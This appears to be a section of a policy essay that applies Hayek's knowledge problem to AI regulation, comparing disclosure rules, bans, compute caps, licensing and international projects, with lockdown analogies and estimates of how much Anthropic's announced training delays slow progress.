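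Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, replied in the comments that regulation often misfires but that a world without it looked even more doomed to him. When another reader asked what he wanted, he gave a minimal and a maximal proposal. The minimal one would require developers to tell the public what their internal models can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. Developers would also have to publish their reasons for believing the models have the intended goals and limits. The maximal one would confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, in which a diverse group of countries would vote on each major training run and send their own experts to argue about its safety.

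Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that people who put the risk of doom at 10% may reasonably fear rules strict enough to satisfy people who put it above 80%. He thought such rules might well lead to totalitarianism, or to governments handling alignment worse than companies would. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Only Ngo's point about government competence concerns the knowledge problem, since a totalitarian government could be very well informed.

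Other people have since drafted plans at most points between Kokotajlo's two. They form a ladder, on which officials generally have more to decide the higher they go:

| Plan | What the authority must know | How fast that changes | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports on what models can do | Which companies must report, and whether they are honest | The companies over years, the models within weeks | Developers |
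| A ban on one specified act | What counts as the act, and whether anyone has done it | Slowly, if the act is simple | Developers and their staff |
| A cap on training compute, with monitoring of chips | Where the chips are, what they are doing, and roughly what size of training run is dangerous | Chips move within months, and the dangerous size falls as methods improve | Chip makers and data centres know about the chips. Nobody knows the dangerous size |
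| A licence for each model or training run | Whether that particular one is safe enough | With every model | Developers know part of it, and nobody knows the rest |
| A single international project | All of this for its own models, plus what to train next and who may use the results | Continually | Project staff know the technical part. Millions of users know what the results are worth to them |

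Governments have gone part of the way towards Kokotajlo's minimal proposal. California, for example, requires large developers to summarise the risks of their internal models, but the summaries go to a state office rather than to the public.

In November 2026, Anthropic imposed on itself a small ban on a specified act. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The 14 days are easy to count, but somebody still has to judge which models advance the frontier and whether fixing a bug in the training software counts as that kind of research.

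*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the simplest cap on compute, which would ban the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computing power. Another treaty proposal, which its promoters announced in the forum post *new ai safety treaty paper out*, is closer to licensing because it would let developers cross its compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight, including audits of their models. Forethought's international project, with its weighted votes and monopoly on frontier training, resembles Kokotajlo's United Nations project but is more detailed.

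### A ban or a licence

Licensing sounds milder than a ban because it lets safe models through. It also requires officials to tell safe models from dangerous ones, which a ban doesn't. Suppose that developers want to train 100 models, of which one would cause a disaster and each of the other 99 would be worth $10 billion to the public. A ban gives up $990 billion. An examiner who wrongly rejects 10% of the safe models preserves $891 billion of that, but may also approve the dangerous one. If m is the chance of that mistake and L is the loss from the disaster, licensing does better than the ban when

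m × L < $891 billion.

For Ball's $5 trillion cyberattack, it would be acceptable for the examiner to miss the dangerous model up to 18% of the time. For human extinction, counted as before at $1 million a life, the examiner would have to miss the model less than once in about 9,000 attempts. Weitzman's comparison of prices and limits doesn't settle the choice between a ban and a licence, because both are limits.

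Nobody can show that examiners are nearly that good. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that people don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Examiners would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would end up continuing dangerously "with a stamp of approval", and warns that examiners could favour some companies over others.

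Westover works with the AI Futures Project and prefers blunter rules as a stopgap. One such rule would forbid developers to use any model made after January 2026 for AI research and development. An inspector can apply that rule by checking a date. Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2024, saying that the appeal of calling for a pause was that companies would find it harder to capture than something more nuanced.

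His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, nevertheless wants governments to be able to block particular models. Lifland accepts that the current state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable, but thinks trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits is even worse. The two positions are compatible if officials use the power to block models as a backstop to a simple rule.

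A ban is simple to apply, but it also blocks benefits. If none of the 100 models was dangerous, the public would lose a trillion dollars for nothing and, as Kirzner warned, would never see the discoveries it had missed. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Officials who applied the ban did not have to assess any trial designs. It is hard to say how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, since none had been licensed by the mid-2020s, but a regulator who judged each trial separately could have let the safest ones start decades earlier.

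### Lockdowns and essential businesses

The Covid-19 pandemic showed that a ban with one purpose can quickly require a plan. In March 2020 many governments ordered people to stay at home to stop the virus from overwhelming hospitals. But hospitals need clean laundry, oxygen and food. The food needs packaging and lorries, and the lorries need tyres and mechanics. Governments therefore drew up lists of businesses that could stay open.

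The American agency responsible for protecting infrastructure published a list of essential workers on March 19 and had to revise it nine days later. Pennsylvania allowed "life-sustaining" businesses to operate and let others apply for waivers. More than 40,000 applied in about two weeks, and state auditors later found that officials had changed their answers to hundreds of them. Pennsylvania closed its liquor shops, while New York classed its own as essential. That autumn the Welsh government told supermarkets to stop selling non-essential goods, so staff covered shelves of clothes and kettles.

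These officials were ranking other people's purposes and had to guess which small supplier a ventilator factory could not do without, tasks that Hayek said a planner cannot do well.

Mark Pennington, a political economist at King's College London, applied Hayek to the pandemic in *Hayek on Complexity, Uncertainty and Pandemic Response* (2021). He accepted that government action could be justified, but argued that a pandemic is a complex phenomenon in Hayek's sense and that policymakers have few ways to tell better responses from worse ones, or to do so in time. A shop can learn from its sales that it has stocked the wrong goods, but a government that closes restaurants and then sees infections fall cannot tell whether the closures caused the fall, because frightened customers may have stayed away anyway. Pennington concluded that societies should return to markets as early as they can.

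Later evidence supports him on this point. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. They estimated that customer visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and that legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points, with most of the fall due to people's own decisions to stay away.

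There are two answers to Pennington. First, individuals knew as little about the virus as governments did, and had less reason to care whether they infected strangers. Waiting for better evidence also risked many more infections, because if cases double every three days, they multiply by about 25 in two weeks. Second, governments could have pursued the same goal without the lists, by limiting the number of people in a given space or requiring masks and ventilation, and leaving the owner of a garden centre to work out how to comply. Such rules resemble the sanitary rules that Hayek accepted in 1944, and many governments later moved towards them. The lists grew because the original prohibition covered nearly everything people do.

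Neither answer refutes Pennington's conclusion about leaving an emergency early. For AI, the comparison suggests asking how many other activities depend on the forbidden one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a hospital that relies on one would not need permission to stay open. In that respect a cap on training differs from a lockdown, though it would become more like one if businesses came to depend on getting better models every few months.

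### Where allocation comes back

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues still leaves officials much to allocate. Its technical body could authorise larger training runs for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the exemption. An official would have to decide whether a model trained on most of biology is medical technology or a general-purpose model labelled as medical. Companies would have good reason to present whatever they wanted to build as medicine, as shops did to call themselves essential during the 2020 lockdowns.

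The draft treaty is best known for its ban, but it would also require licenses for smaller runs. The requirement begins at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which sixteen H100 chips reach in about a week. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve such a run in writing before it started, and the developer could use only techniques on an official whitelist. A researcher with a new idea would first have to persuade the technical body to add it to the list.

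A cap on total chips requires somebody to divide up computing power, while a cap on the size of each run does not, because one company's run takes nothing away from another's. The draft allows the United States and China to limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to what is needed to replace old ones and provide "modest expansion for approved applications". Officials would then choose between uses such as weather forecasting and drug discovery, much as Hayek's planner chooses between pigs and buses. They could avoid most of these choices by auctioning the permitted chips and deciding only the total.

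Substitutes are the hardest part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same margin of safety, the treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall at the same rate:

| Years after signing | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
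| 4 | 0.2 |

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which explains the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The limit would therefore reach ordinary home computers within about four years. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring these computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they propose restricting research to slow the improvement in methods.

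That turns a rule about large machines into a rule about ideas. A division of the technical body would classify work as controlled, prohibited or unrestricted, and would redraw the boundaries as research changed. The restrictions cover more efficient AI chips, for example, so an engineer who found a way to make those chips use less electricity might have broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the task to be manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research that matters. Inspectors may be able to find a group that small, but they would still need to know which of its ideas would lead to superintelligence.

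Some substitutes would remain legal. The draft's definition of restricted methods leaves out prompting, or changing a model's instructions without retraining it. But Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical test, and they want officials to watch for this.

*Safe Stasis Fallacy* uses nuclear power as a warning. Campaigners delayed it without reducing the demand for electricity, so utilities burned more coal. The post concludes that both stopping and continuing AI carry risks, not that stopping would be wrong. A regulator considering a ban therefore needs to forecast both what it will prevent and what people will do instead, and much of the knowledge needed for the second forecast is local.

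### Deciding when a pause may end

Officials can start a pause because of a general worry, but they need more specific knowledge to end one. The draft treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, governments can control misuse, and a globally monitored project exists to proceed cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

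Somebody would have to decide which experts' agreement counts, and those experts would be vouching for methods that nobody had tried on a superintelligence, since the treaty forbids building one. Because the United States and China must both consent to any major change, either government could prolong a pause that benefited it by claiming to be unconvinced.

In an exchange under Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Matthew Barnett, who was much less worried about AI, pointed out that about 0.7% of the world's people die each year. If AGI could have saved them, a year's delay would have to raise the chance of a good outcome by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

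Suppose a ten-year pause would raise that chance by R percentage points. On Kokotajlo's guess, the first year adds R/2 points and each of the other nine adds R/18 on average. The first year is then worthwhile if R is above 1.4, and the rest are if R is above 12.6. Someone who thinks R is 5 should support a pause for only a year. Kokotajlo thought the first year alone would add ten points or more, so R would be at least 20 and each later year would still add at least 1.1 points on average. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10%, and doubted that any measure could remove so much of it.

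This calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that AGI would quickly end all deaths, so nobody should use it to set a date. But it shows that two governments could agree to begin a pause and then disagree about ending it because of a number that neither can measure. A fixed expiry date would avoid that disagreement but could end the pause before anyone has learned anything. Governments could also require a new vote to extend the pause, which would put the burden of proof on those who want more time.

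### Six weeks or three days

Even the effects of a short, simple delay are hard to predict. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a sequel to his September essay on slowing AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In it, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purposes were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

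Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, so much of the progress continues without the training run.

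Amodei was describing how the delay hurts Anthropic in a race, which the company is well placed to judge. Lifland, by contrast, was estimating when a certain level of danger will arrive, which depends on every developer's research and on how much AI speeds up that research.

The project's model gives very different results for a waiting period like Anthropic's 14-day rule. Amodei also proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

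| Measure | Length | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Six weeks, once | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting period after each new model | 14 days | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 37 days for superintelligence |
| Waiting period after each new model | 60 days (Lifland's estimate is for 60 to 90) | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 126 days for superintelligence |

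An official who assumed that each day of waiting adds a day of safety would overestimate the effect of the pretraining delay by a factor of about 17 and underestimate the effect of the 60-day wait on superintelligence by a factor of two. The 60-day wait presumably has more effect because it recurs with every AI model. All these figures come from one group's model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Even if the dangerous capabilities arrive, no one will be able to observe when they would have arrived without the delay.

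Häggström, a critic of Amodei's approach, compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, asked the American government to help develop the tools for choosing a speed, because they do not exist yet. It did not claim to know the right one. The following month, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) listed options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*, calling them tentative and less thought-through than their international plan.

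Westover describes the ideal as a competent organisation that decides at every moment how much and what kind of AI research is good to do. He adds that this isn't feasible to agree on or legislate, so the organisation is as imaginary as Hayek's planner with complete data.

The case for Anthropic's six-week delay does not depend entirely on a forecast, however, because the company can test in January whether its weights are harder to steal. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. A pause tied to a task people can check requires much less knowledge than one meant to postpone superintelligence.

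### Toner's case against central control

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes AI risk seriously but thinks many people who share her concern rely too much on control. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between "dynamism", a world of constant experiment and competition in which people act on their own knowledge, and "stasis", a regulated world that values stability and control.

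Toner sees stasis in several habits of the AI safety community. Many of its members have assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and perhaps that one would be safest. They have tried to keep powerful models in few hands. For some months in 2023, many of them treated licensing as the obvious policy, although two workshops Toner helped to organise that August concluded it wasn't feasible at the time. They also like to work backwards from a "theory of victory", which usually ends with one project building AGI and leaves what happens next for later.

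Her objection is partly about power and partly about knowledge. She argues that averting a catastrophe by massively concentrating power is not success, because a good future needs decentralised experiment and adjustment. She also thinks that when people plan for technologies so dangerous that only total control could contain them, they neglect what those plans would do in a world without such technologies.

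She accepts that people must prevent catastrophic misuse and misalignment, because either could end dynamism altogether. She supports open models but would make a narrow exception for frontier models, putting some "precautionary friction" in the way of their open release. Otherwise she favours transparency, whistleblower protection, outside auditors and technologies that defend against other technologies. Most of this belongs near the bottom of the ladder. She admits that she has no full solution.

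One published reply accepts much of this but argues that dynamism itself depends on a fairly predictable world. Postrel wanted people to be able to make lasting commitments and build their own local rules, and both take time. The reply draws on Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which warned that change can come too fast for institutions to adapt. On this view, freedom for AI developers can reduce everyone else's freedom, and the least cautious people should not be able to decide alone to build AI smarter than humans. The reply calls for stronger norms of caution in a few dangerous fields and a collective decision about whether to build such systems at all, but it does not defend central planning.

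Toner and this critic could therefore both oppose a single international project, which would concentrate power and need more knowledge than any other plan on the ladder. Toner would find a ban on large training runs harder to dismiss if it applied to governments as well as companies, since nobody would own the forbidden models. Her objection would apply again if enforcing the ban came to require inspecting people's home computers.
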